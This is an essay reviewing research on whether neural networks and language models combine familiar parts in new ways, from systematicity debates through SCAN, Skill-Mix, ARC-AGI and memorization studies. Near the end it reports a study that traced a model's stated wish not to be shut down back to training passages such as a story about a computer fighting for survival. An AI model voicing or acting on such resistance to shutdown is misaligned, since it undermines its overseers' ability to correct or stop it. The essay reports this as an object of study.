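In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this ability to argue against connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the connections between them. They pointed to what they called systematicity, meaning that anyone who can think one thought can also think others built from the same parts. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

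1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of how the mind is built should explain why the two abilities go together.
3. The classical theory, on which the mind manipulates symbols much as a computer program does, explains it. Both thoughts contain the same symbols in different positions, and the same operations apply to both.
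4. Connectionism does not explain it, because one can just as easily build a network that represents "John loves Mary" and has no means of representing the reverse.
5. If a network does contain symbols with parts, and operations that act on those parts, it is only a way of implementing the classical theory.

They concluded that connectionism is either wrong about the mind or merely describes its hardware.

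Paul Smolensky gave the main connectionist reply, which rejected the fifth premise. He represented John, Mary, and the roles of lover and beloved as lists of numbers. To represent John as the lover, he multiplied every number in John's list by every number in the list for "lover", which gives a table. He made a second table for Mary as the beloved and added the two to represent "John loves Mary". The sum differs from the one for "Mary loves John", and simple arithmetic recovers who has which role. No single unit stands for John, so the network contains no classical symbols, but the parts of the thought still affect what the network does next.

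Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered that a network can use such tables but does not have to, so systematicity remains unexplained. This has some force as a point about explaining the human mind. But they concede that a network could be systematic, so the interesting question is whether training makes it so. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) describes the evidence from the following decades as inconclusive.

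### Holding out "jump"

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni proposed a cleaner test in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). Their data set, SCAN, contains about 20,000 commands in simplified English, each paired with the actions that carry it out. One command is "jump opposite left after walk around left". "Around left" means turning left before each of four repetitions of the action, "opposite left" means turning left twice and then acting, and "after" means the second half is carried out first. The correct output is LTURN WALK four times, then LTURN LTURN JUMP.

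A compositional test trains a model on all the parts but holds out some combinations of them for testing. In the best-known version, the training set contains "jump" only as a command on its own, with the output JUMP. The other verbs, "walk", "run" and "look", appear in every kind of command, such as "walk twice" or "look around left". The test set consists of the longer commands that contain "jump". A network that has learned what "twice" does to a verb should output JUMP JUMP for "jump twice".

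Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time. When they split the commands at random between training and testing, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. When they trained on commands that take up to 22 actions and tested on longer ones, it got about 14%. On the "jump" test, no network got more than about 1%. But when they held out "turn left" instead, accuracy was around 90%, probably because turning left is also part of the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left".

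The failure on "jump" is more reasonable than it looks. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that the networks had memorized biases that exist in the training set, where "jump" never occurs next to another word. A person would assume that a new verb behaves like other verbs, but that assumption comes from a lifetime of language, and these networks had been trained only on SCAN. The paper's own network, which processes word order separately from word meanings, did substantially better.

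Other follow-ups had mixed results. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) held out combinations such as "jump around right", whose words the network had already seen in other combinations. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the network generalized considerably more than before, but still without systematic rules. That paper also describes a later experiment in which another type of network did better on SCAN and made errors that followed no rule. *Jump to better conclusions* reversed the task, requiring networks to turn actions back into commands, and found that those that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed task.

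Two larger benchmarks from 2020 applied the method to more natural language. In COGS, by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, a model must convert English sentences into their logical forms. A noun such as "hedgehog" may appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. Networks scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences and 16% to 35% on the new combinations. CFQ, from Google, has about 240,000 questions, largely about films, that a model must translate into database queries. CFQ divides the questions so that individual words and grammatical rules are about equally common in training and testing, while their combinations differ as much as possible. Models scored over 95% when the questions were divided randomly and under 20% when they were divided this way.

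In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a much better result in Nature. They first showed 25 people 14 examples from a made-up language in which, for instance, "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant three repetitions of whatever came before it. People's answers to new instructions followed the rules 80.7% of the time. The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 100,000 such languages. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network had to work out each language from its examples. It followed the rules 82.4% of the time, and because its training included human-like mistakes, it tended to make mistakes similar to people's. The same method brought error rates below 1% on the "jump" test and on the parts of COGS that put known words in new positions.

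This shows that a standard network can learn to be systematic. It also suggests that people are a little less systematic, at least in their behavior, than the first premise of the 1988 argument claims. But Lake and Baroni's network had practiced this particular skill 100,000 times, and it got everything wrong on longer action sequences and unfamiliar sentence structures. It had learned to put new words into familiar arrangements but not to extend those arrangements.

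### Multiplication as a graph

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied this question in large language models, using three tasks that require many dependent steps: multiplying whole numbers, solving logic-grid puzzles (in which clues determine who lives in which house with which pet), and picking numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking two neighbors. They represented each problem as a computation graph, a diagram in which points are values and arrows show the steps that produce one value from others. For 7 × 49, the graph begins with the digits 7, 4 and 9. One step multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, which gives the digit 3 and a carried 6. Another multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, and adding the carried 6 gives 34. Joining 34 and 3 gives 343. Larger numbers need deeper and wider graphs, so the researchers could use a graph's depth and width to measure a problem's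 complexity.

GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and accuracy on all three tasks fell towards zero as the problems grew. To rule out lack of practice as the cause, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, most of the possible ones up to a certain size. The model became almost perfect on problems of those sizes that it had not seen in training, but failed on larger ones. Training it on fully worked solutions gave the same result. Because networks sometimes start to generalize late, the researchers also spent $90,000 on continuing the training long after accuracy had levelled off, but this did not help.

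Dziri and colleagues then counted how often each test problem's partial calculations, or sub-graphs, had occurred in the training data. The sub-graphs in problems the model solved were more common in training than those in problems it failed. They concluded that the models match pieces of a calculation with pieces they have seen and do not learn the general procedure. They also found that models use shortcuts. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Shortcuts like this often let a model get the ends of an answer right even when it gets the middle wrong.

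The failure on larger problems is good evidence that fine-tuned GPT-3 had not learned a general method for long multiplication. The evidence from sub-graphs is weaker, because common sub-graphs also tend to be small and easy, and even a learner with a general method would make fewer mistakes on steps it had practiced more. The model's near-perfect scores on unseen problems of a familiar size are evidence that it was not just recalling memorized answers.

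In later models, the finding has held up fairly well for immediate answers but less well when models write out their reasoning. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but even the best cannot solve five-digit ones. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), which counted a product as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right, GPT-5 scored 14.2% with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 42.2% at its maximum. The developers of the ZebraLogic benchmark reported that o1 solved 81% of its logic-grid puzzles.

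Dziri and colleagues had written that instructing a model to work step by step could not overcome the problem, because a model that produces one token at a time has no overview of the task. Their claim was a reasonable description of GPT-3 and GPT-4, but it was wrong as a limit on this type of system, which includes GPT-5.

Two studies help to explain why. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) writes out what each digit of a product requires. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0. To get digit *k*, one adds up all products of digits whose positions sum to *k*, adds the carry from the previous position, keeps the last digit of the total and carries the rest. For 27 × 62:

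- Position 0: 7 × 2 = 14, so write 4 and carry 1.
- Position 1: 2 × 2 + 7 × 6 + 1 = 47, so write 7 and carry 4.
- Position 2: 2 × 6 + 4 = 16, which completes 1674.

In longer numbers, a middle digit depends on many distant digits, and a model trained only on questions and answers never learns to combine them. The same model does learn to combine them if training starts with written steps and gradually removes them. So the network can carry out the procedure, but ordinary training didn't teach it to.

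*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained small models on multiplication problems, only some of which (for instance 10% or 25%) included the working. When such a model always chose the most probable next token (temperature zero), it skipped the working and got almost every answer wrong. When it sampled at random, it sometimes wrote out the working, and in some runs its accuracy roughly matched the share of training examples that included the working. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, made it write out the working every time, and accuracy rose to 100%. Anyone who tested the model at temperature zero before reinforcement learning would have concluded that it could not multiply.

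### Counting combinations

Researchers can hold out "jump" because they control the training data. GPT-4's training data is secret, so in *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tried to show by calculation that a combination was probably new.

The researchers listed 101 language skills and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and dueling. The skills all have Wikipedia entries and include metaphor, red herring (a distracting, irrelevant point) and modus ponens (reasoning of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"). For each trial, a program picks a topic and *k* skills at random. The model receives definitions and examples of the skills and must write a short text on the topic that uses all of them in at most *k* − 1 sentences, so at least one sentence must use more than one skill. For full marks, the text must show all the skills, stay on topic, make sense and keep to the limit. The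 researchers used 100 combinations for each value of *k*, gave each model three attempts and counted the best.

With GPT-4 as the grader, GPT-4 got full marks on 94% of combinations of two skills, 68% with three, 52% with four, 36% with five and 29% with six. GPT-3.5 scored 4% with five skills, and most other models already failed with three. The exercise is hard enough that the researchers needed over seven minutes on average to write an answer with four skills.

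In the simple form of the counting argument, there are (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / 120, or about 75 million, ways to choose five skills from 100. Pairing each set with one of 100 topics gives about 7.5 billion combinations. That number alone is not enough to conclude that most of the combinations were missing from the training text. The researchers estimate that RedPajama, a public collection of web text and books, contains up to 50 billion sentences, which leaves room for every combination to appear several times.

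The argument depends on the skills being rare. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check thousands of three-sentence passages from RedPajama for individual skills and topics. After leaving out 17 common skills, they found that an average skill occurs in at most 1.44% of passages and an average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages, out of 50 billion, that contain five particular skills and a particular topic is 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion, or about 0.07. The table compares this with GPT-4's results when the researchers removed the common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the answer mentioned by name.

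| Number of skills | Expected passages per combination | Combinations on which GPT-4 got full marks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% |

With four skills, the calculation gives no reason to think that any of GPT-4's successful combinations were new. With five, at most about 7% of combinations can have occurred in the text. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so at least around two fifths of its successes were new, even if it succeeded on every combination that had occurred. With six skills, practically all of its successes were new. The 7.5 billion does not affect this comparison, because it multiplies both the number of combinations in the text and the number GPT-4 can produce.

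The calculation allows for some combinations being much more likely than others, because it assumes the worst case, in which GPT-4's successes include every combination that ever occurred. It does not allow for skills that tend to occur together. For example, people who use red herrings may also use metaphors, since both are used to persuade. Suppose the skills occur in only five sixths of all passages. Any two of them then occur together 1.2 times as often as independence predicts, which is easy to miss, but any five occur together about twice as often, which is enough to account for all of GPT-4's five-skill successes. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs, because larger groups take too much computation. The six-skill result is much safer. It would hold despite an error of about eightyfold, or if GPT-4's training data were ten times the size of RedPajama. The five-skill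 result would not hold with that much data.

However, the stricter figures are based on few successes. The researchers' description suggests that they started with the original 100 combinations and discarded every one that included a common skill. If so, about 39 combinations remained for five skills and 32 for six, and the 12% and 8% would represent about five and three successful texts.

The grading is also weak, because GPT-4 marked its own work and, with a total of only three texts, leniency could make a large difference. The researchers found that LLaMA-2, the other grader they tried, was more generous overall and favored its own family of models, and that GPT models had a smaller bias of the same kind. Human marking was not a firm standard either, because five language researchers disagreed with one another more than their average differed from GPT-4's marks.

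How much the skills have to interact is also debatable. In one answer about dueling, GPT-4 writes as a duelist who compares a fight to a dance, says victory is as certain as the fall of a dropped object, claims to be nimble like most duelists of similar reputation, and blames any defeat on the uneven ground. Each skill more or less has its own clause. Fitting them into one coherent boast takes some ability but is less demanding than multiplication, where every step needs the result of an earlier one.

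Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024) reports that Sébastien Bubeck called this kind of combination "the essence of creativity", and that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thought the work settled whether language models are "stochastic parrots". That phrase comes from a 2021 paper co-written by the linguist Emily Bender. Skill-Mix defines a parrot narrowly, as a system that cannot correctly use a combination it has not seen. GPT-4 probably isn't one by that definition, but Bender's paper was also about whether the models' words refer to anything, which counting combinations cannot settle.

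*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) tested whether a model can learn to combine skills. Fine-tuning a small LLaMA-2 model on good texts that used one, two or three skills raised the share of its three-skill texts that earned full marks from 2% to 24%. Part of the gain may have come from knowing the individual skills better, because training on single skills alone raised the single-skill score from 52% to 87%. The model trained on up to three skills also improved at combining four and five.

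### Horses and astronauts

The best-known example of a missing combination comes from image generators. In 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 became famous for pictures of an astronaut riding a horse. Gary Marcus pointed out that when users asked for a horse riding an astronaut, they usually got the astronaut on top again. The model drew the right parts but in the more common arrangement, which is almost exactly Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of John and Mary.

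More recent generators can usually draw the horse on top, but this prompt has been public for years, so it is now poor evidence. A bet that the blogger Scott Alexander made in June 2022 provides better evidence. He wagered that within three years a model would correctly draw at least three of five scenes, each with several details that the model could easily attach to the wrong object, such as an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. He claimed victory within months but withdrew the claim when readers disputed the pictures. In 2025 the image generator in GPT-4o met the conditions. The scenes were also public by then, though far less famous than the horse prompt.

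### ARC-AGI and unfamiliar rules

SCAN keeps the rules the same and changes the combinations, but in the ARC-AGI tests the solver must also discover the rule. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first of these tests in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, such as filling every closed outline with yellow. The solver must work out the change and apply it to another grid. The tasks rely only on what their designers call core knowledge, which includes the ideas that objects persist and collide and that shapes have an inside and an outside. Every task has its own rule, so a stored answer should be useless.

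*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the foundation that runs the tests, gives their history. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden tasks with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. The best contest score on the first test was 53.5% in 2024. Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, uses the same kind of grid but requires several rules at once, and an average task takes people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The best contest score on it in 2025 was 24%. On December 4, 2026, the foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen's system had scored 91.25% and that three other teams had passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Chen's was the first system to win the Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

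ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has a few possible actions, but must find out what they do and what counts as winning. Later levels are designed to combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers tried to make each game unlike the others. They regarded two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. The score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number people needed on their first try, and 100% means the system finished every level at least as efficiently as people did.

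| Date (2026) | Model | Official setup | With the provider's own memory functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The first two figures come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the September ones from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December ones from Faisal.

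Part of the dispute is about the last column. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected that the official harness had held its model back. OpenAI's version carried the model's reasoning over from one move to the next and condensed long histories. According to The Decoder, Chollet had argued at the launch that a general intelligence should need no special help with a new task if ordinary people need none. In reply to OpenAI, he rejected harnesses built for the test but accepted general settings that any customer can use (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

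That seems the right place to draw the line, because people who play these games remember their recent thoughts, and letting a model do the same gives it no information about the rules. Custom harnesses are harder to judge. NVIDIA (2026) used one to raise Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public games with a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and plan with it. They also used another model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. These scores show what a model can do after people have given it a good method for this type of problem.

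The dispute is also about preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could defeat the earlier tests without seeing any hidden tasks. A model generates new tasks of the same kind, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. Eventually the hidden tasks are so similar to the practiced ones that the model barely has to adapt. The foundation believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. As evidence it cites Gemini 3, which referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 in its reasoning. Those are the correct codes for ARC tasks, but the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor the name of the test. This shows that the model had been trained on a good deal of ARC material and recognized the format, but not how much that helped.

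*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) also suggests that massive synthetic data explains most of the gains. It reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96.0% on the first test and 84.6% on the second, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 93.0% to 68.8%. Drops of that size fit this explanation, but they fit others equally well because the second test is harder for people too. According to The Decoder, AI laboratories beat the first test through relentless optimization.

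ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. The model turned each game into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the state. It may have learned this approach from practice on similar games, and the public games had been available for months. But it still had to find the rules of each hidden game by playing, and a system that could only repeat familiar solutions would have needed many more moves than a person. This is stronger evidence than any earlier test gave that models can combine known parts in new ways, though it covers small, fully visible worlds with exact rules. The foundation plans a fourth test for early 2027, aimed at tasks that call for new ideas.

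### What a hold-out means for a model trained on the web

Lake and Baroni trained their network from scratch, so they knew that any command missing from the training set, such as "jump twice", was new to it. A model trained on the web has already been trained on "jump twice", "jump to the left" and many other phrases with "jump", so leaving these commands out of a later round of training does little to make them new. SCAN has also been public since 2017. In 2022, researchers at Google got over 99% on its test of longer commands by giving a language model 14 worked examples and having it break each command into smaller ones. This was a real advance in getting models to do the task, but it didn't test what a learner can infer from SCAN alone.

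Pretrained models had done well on COGS, the benchmark in which "hedgehog" appears only as a subject during training, but they had already been trained on general text that used the word as an object. In 2022, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky tested the effect of this exposure by replacing the restricted words with invented strings of letters, or with new tokens for which the model had no stored information. T5 did worse in both cases, especially with the new tokens, and the drop was larger for versions trained on more text. The earlier scores had therefore been too high. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because a token with random contents may disrupt a model in ways that an unfamiliar word would not disrupt a person.

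Invented words also make only the vocabulary new to the model. A researcher can replace "hedgehog" with a made-up word, but a web-trained model has still learned relative clauses and the idea that a word like "twice" applies to any verb. That prior learning ruins a study of how systematicity could arise from limited experience, but it matters less to someone who wants to know what a model can do now, as long as the combinations in the test are new.

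We can usually say only that a combination is probably new to a model, since even a search of open training data can miss paraphrases. Private tasks help, but the foundation behind ARC-AGI now thinks that they must also differ in kind from anything the designers have published. Small networks still allow a clean test, though we learn less from them about large ones. One 2026 entry to ARC-AGI-2 was a network with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that its makers had trained from scratch. It scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than the previous year's contest winner had scored on the private tasks.

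## Is it only template-filling, and what follows if it is?

Someone who accepts that a model has combined familiar parts in a new way can still object that combining is all it did. The objection is a short argument:

1. The output fits a pattern that the system had stored.
2. Filling a stored pattern takes no general ability.
3. So the output is no evidence of a general ability.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But a system with general ability could have produced the same output, so the premises don't show that the system lacks this ability, which is a stronger conclusion that critics sometimes draw.

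The trouble is that the argument works only if "pattern" has a single meaning that makes both premises true. If a pattern is a run of words, we can search for it in the training data, and most long runs in a model's output are not there. If a pattern can be something as general as a method of proof, nearly every output fits one, but filling it may take a great deal of ability.

### Parrots, retrieval and stored programs

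Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed, guided by probability, not meaning. They argue that text contains only the form of language, so a model trained on text has no access to meaning, and readers supply it. They add that models had passed tests of understanding by using accidental cues. For example, if the correct options in a test contain the word "not" more often than the wrong ones, a model can score well without following the argument, and its score will fall once the word is equally common in both.

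The point about cues is a claim about capability, so testers can check it. Test scores can't settle the philosophical question of whether a system trained only on text can mean anything by its words, since a model might mean nothing by "1674" and still multiply 27 by 62 correctly every time.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares language models with databases. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he calls what models do "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns the exact record it stored, while a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word and mixes its sources, which explains both its creativity and its fabrications. Kambhampati thinks models are very good at suggesting ideas but denies that they do principled reasoning, which for him requires some way to establish that a hunch is correct.

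Kambhampati also calls large language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, traditionally by counting what followed those words in the training data. He puts the original ChatGPT at roughly n = 3,001. This is a fair description of the model's input and output. But a table of counts for runs of 3,000 words would be useless, because hardly any such run occurs twice. The model must somehow treat a new run as similar to old ones, and calling it an n-gram model doesn't explain how.

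François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, gives models more credit in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023). He starts from word2vec, a 2013 system that represented words as lists of numbers, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen". Chollet thinks of a modern model as a store of millions of far more complicated operations, which he calls vector programs. In the prompt "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", one part selects the program, while "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. This is a template with slots, except that the model has to run the program to get the output. Since the programs lie in a continuous space, a prompt can also land between two of them. Chollet says this can produce generalization as well as errors, and that his picture is only one mental model among several.

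He was more critical in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), where he wrote that a system that can only "memorize, fetch, apply" may reach any level of skill at any task with the right training data, but cannot pick up a new skill on the fly. Even so, a person who could do every task in the training data at any level of skill would be very able, though perhaps helpless in an unfamiliar job.

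### How much of the wording is copied?

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, tested the literal form of the critique on GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, and three smaller models trained on Wikipedia. They had each model continue 1,000 openings of existing texts for about 1,000 words each. They counted a run of words as new if it appeared neither in the training data nor earlier in the same text. Since people reuse phrases too, they also counted new runs in the human continuations.

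| What counts as new | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Two words in a row (Wikipedia models) | 2–3% | 6% |
| Three words in a row (Wikipedia models) | 17–22% | 31% |
| Two words in a particular grammatical relation (GPT-2) | 3% | 5% |
| The sequence of parts of speech in a whole sentence (GPT-2) | 65% | 63% |

The models were less original than people over short stretches of text and about as original over long ones. Runs of more than six words were almost always new, and were new more often than in human writing. But GPT-2 sometimes reproduced passages of over 1,000 words. The copied 100-word passages appeared in the training data more than ten times on average. Wikipedia, for instance, has well over a hundred formulaic articles about a yearly rowing race, and the smaller models copied from them.

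The last row of the table counts against the idea that GPT-2 merely put words into memorized sentence frames, because nearly two thirds of its sentences had a frame that no training sentence had. GPT-2 also coined words. When a prompt contained LHAW, an abbreviation absent from the training data, the model correctly wrote "LHAWs", which suggests a rule for plurals. Elsewhere it turned "torero", the Spanish word for a bullfighter, into "tornro" and "tearingros", apparently by swapping in forms of the verb "tear". It was worse at meaning. For example, it described a 4 ml tank that holds 10.4 ml.

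*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) looks for shorter frames. It tags each word with its part of speech and defines a template as a sequence of four to eight tags that recurs often in a collection of texts. "A slow and clumsy sequel" and "a warm and funny film" both fit article–adjective–"and"–adjective–noun. The study found that models use such templates more than people do, and that 76% of the templates in their output also occur in their training data, compared with 35% for human-written text. This fits with McCoy's results if models build new sentences out of well-worn phrases. The study is good evidence of a monotonous style but weak evidence about reasoning, since a correct proof and an incorrect one can have the same grammar.

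McCoy and colleagues also found that every setting that made the models' text more novel lowered its quality. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the harmonic mean of two scores, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of short word runs absent from the training data and *b* is a quality rating between 0 and 1. This mean stays low if either score is low. A text with 90% new runs and a quality of 0.1 gets 0.18, while one with 0.5 on both gets 0.5. Models trained only to predict text scored below human references on stories, poetry and practical problems such as improvising a tool, mostly because their quality was lower. After further training on instructions, one model beat the human references at writing lines of poetry but stayed well behind at improvising tools. GPT-4o rated the quality, and its ratings agreed only moderately with people's.

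### Looking for the same content in other words

A model could copy an idea without copying any words, so Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) search by meaning in *Un-Attributability*. They cut the training data into passages of up to 512 tokens and retrieve the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to the output's. A second model compares these with the output in more detail, and the best match gives the score. They then do the same for human writing outside the training data. They call an output new if its best match is weaker than the human text's.

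One study tested two families of small models, SmolLM and SmolLM2, whose training data is public. When the models continued a human text, SmolLM was about as novel as people and SmolLM2 slightly less so. Both were less novel when they wrote without a prompt. Their correct solutions to grade-school math problems were about as close to the training data as the reference solutions were. On factual questions, most models gave answers further from the training data than the reference answers were, especially after training on instructions.

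A published example shows why distance from the training data is hard to interpret. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, one version of SmolLM2 answered that it isn't harmful, which closely matched training text. The instruction-trained version warned of a blockage in the digestive system and scored as much more novel. The researchers count both answers as correct, but the reference answer says that the gum simply passes through. Gum does very rarely cause blockages, but the warning resembles a common misconception that was probably somewhere in the training data. The answer with the higher novelty score was therefore no better, and it may not have been new.

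Even a perfect search would test only whether the content is new. A sum with new numbers has no close match in meaning, but the model may still have produced it using a stored procedure. Conversely, finding a match doesn't show that the model used it, as Davydov and colleagues acknowledge.

A word-for-word match with the training data can mislead too. Suppose a model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", and the training data contains that exact sentence. The model may have memorized the sentence, or it may have produced "John Doe" because that is a usual name for an unknown man. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) separates the two cases by dividing the probability of the ending after its own opening by its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. The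 ratio is high when the ending is tied to that opening and low when the ending is common anyway. On the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that count as memorized under the usual definition did not count as memorized under the new test.

Tiwari and colleagues treat the common endings as generalization. That is reasonable if the worry is leaking private records, but a critic could reply that a phrase the model attaches to many openings is exactly what "stored pattern" means. Their test shows that the model did not depend on one passage, but not whether the model did more than repeat a stock phrase.

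### Images that share a layout

The clearest evidence of copied templates comes from image generators. Many training images share a layout, such as a shop's photos of the same phone case with fifty different prints. A generator may reproduce the layout without copying any one photo.

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, audit such copying with statistical tests. To test whether a generator has memorized a picture, they feed it the picture's caption and measure how much the results resemble the original. They then do the same with captions of other training images that the generator has not memorized. If 300 of these controls all show less resemblance, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 301. Comparing the results with random images instead produced 596 false alarms among 2,365 controls, because a picture made from the caption "red sports car" looks more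 like the original car than like a random photograph.

For Stable Diffusion 2, the researchers had 164 source images and 1,576 generated ones. When the audit looked only for copies of each caption's own source, it certified none of the sources as memorized, even though 1,184 of the generated images, about three quarters, copied some image in the collection. When the researchers compared each prompt's results with the whole collection, the audit flagged 189 of 197 prompts. That figure assumes that ordinary captions are a fair comparison for captions of templated images. With controls matched to each of 56 families of layouts, the audit flagged 27 families.

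The opposite mistake is also common. An older test checks whether generated images are closer to the training images than other real images are. It flagged 10 of 24 generators that had copied practically nothing, because a generator that draws very typical pictures ends up close to all real pictures, whether it trained on them or not. Majhi and Bagchi avoid this by shuffling the labels "training" and "held out" among the real images and checking whether the generator favors the true training set more than the shuffled ones. In their small models, copying fell as the amount of training data grew. A model trained on 200 images produced 401 copies in 500 attempts, two models trained on 1,000 images for the same time produced 2 and 6, and one trained on 50,000 produced none.

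The claim that outputs fit stored patterns is true of some images, some long passages and a great many short phrases, but false of most long text if a pattern means a string of words or a sentence frame. To defend the claim more broadly, a critic has to appeal to more abstract patterns.

### When filling a template takes ability

A system could add three-digit numbers by storing the sums of all 810,000 pairs, but it would fail on four-digit numbers. Column addition needs only 200 stored entries, covering every pair of digits with and without a carried 1, and a rule for moving to the next column. It is still a template, with slots for the digits, and every step is a lookup. But it works for numbers of any length, so a system that applies it reliably has the capability to add.

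The premise that filling a pattern takes no general ability is not always true. It holds when "The capital of [country] is [city]" is filled from a stored list of capitals, but not when a procedure computes what goes in the slots. Whether it holds depends on how many cases the template covers and on who or what chooses and fills it.

Kambhampati distinguishes knowing about planning from making a plan. A model that lists the usual steps of a wedding, such as booking a hall and sending invitations, has filled a loose template. An executable plan must also deal with how the steps affect each other. The invitations can't go out before the hall is confirmed, and the deposit may use up the money for the band. He thinks many published claims about planning rest on tasks where such conflicts could be ignored or were left for a person to resolve.

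The person may not notice doing this. Kambhampati compares it to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture. A user who knows the answer keeps saying "try again" until the model produces it, and then credits the model with the solution. To avoid this, a program can check each answer and ask for another. If the model then succeeds, the model and checker together have a capability, and the number of attempts shows how much the model contributed.

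### What happens inside a model

Outputs alone often can't show whether a model used a narrow template or a broad one, so some researchers trace an answer back to the training data that produced it. Retraining the model without a passage would show directly what that passage contributed, but each test would take a whole training run. An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining. Let *g* be the change in the model's parameters that would most increase the probability of the training passage, and *a* the change that would most increase the probability of the answer. The influence is roughly *a* · *H*⁻¹*g*, where *H* describes how sharply the model's error curves in each direction. If the two changes point the same way, training on the passage made the answer more likely.

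Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to models of several sizes in 2023. One test used a response in which a model had written that it did not want to be shut down. For a small model, the most influential passages mainly shared words with the response. For a model with 52 billion parameters, they shared its theme, and one was a science-fiction story about a computer fighting for survival. But a passage's influence almost disappeared when the researchers reversed the order of its key phrases, which suggests that the large model had also learned something narrower than the general idea.

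Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how five million training documents influenced two models' answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For mathematical questions, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer. They often contained a formula or code for the method, and the same documents tended to influence many questions of one type regardless of the numbers.

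This is direct evidence that models can learn a method from examples and apply it to new numbers, and it fits Chollet's picture of stored programs rather well. It does not show how general the method is. The problems were simple, and the documents were a small sample of the training data. Davydov and colleagues also note that influence functions are fragile when their mathematical assumptions fail.

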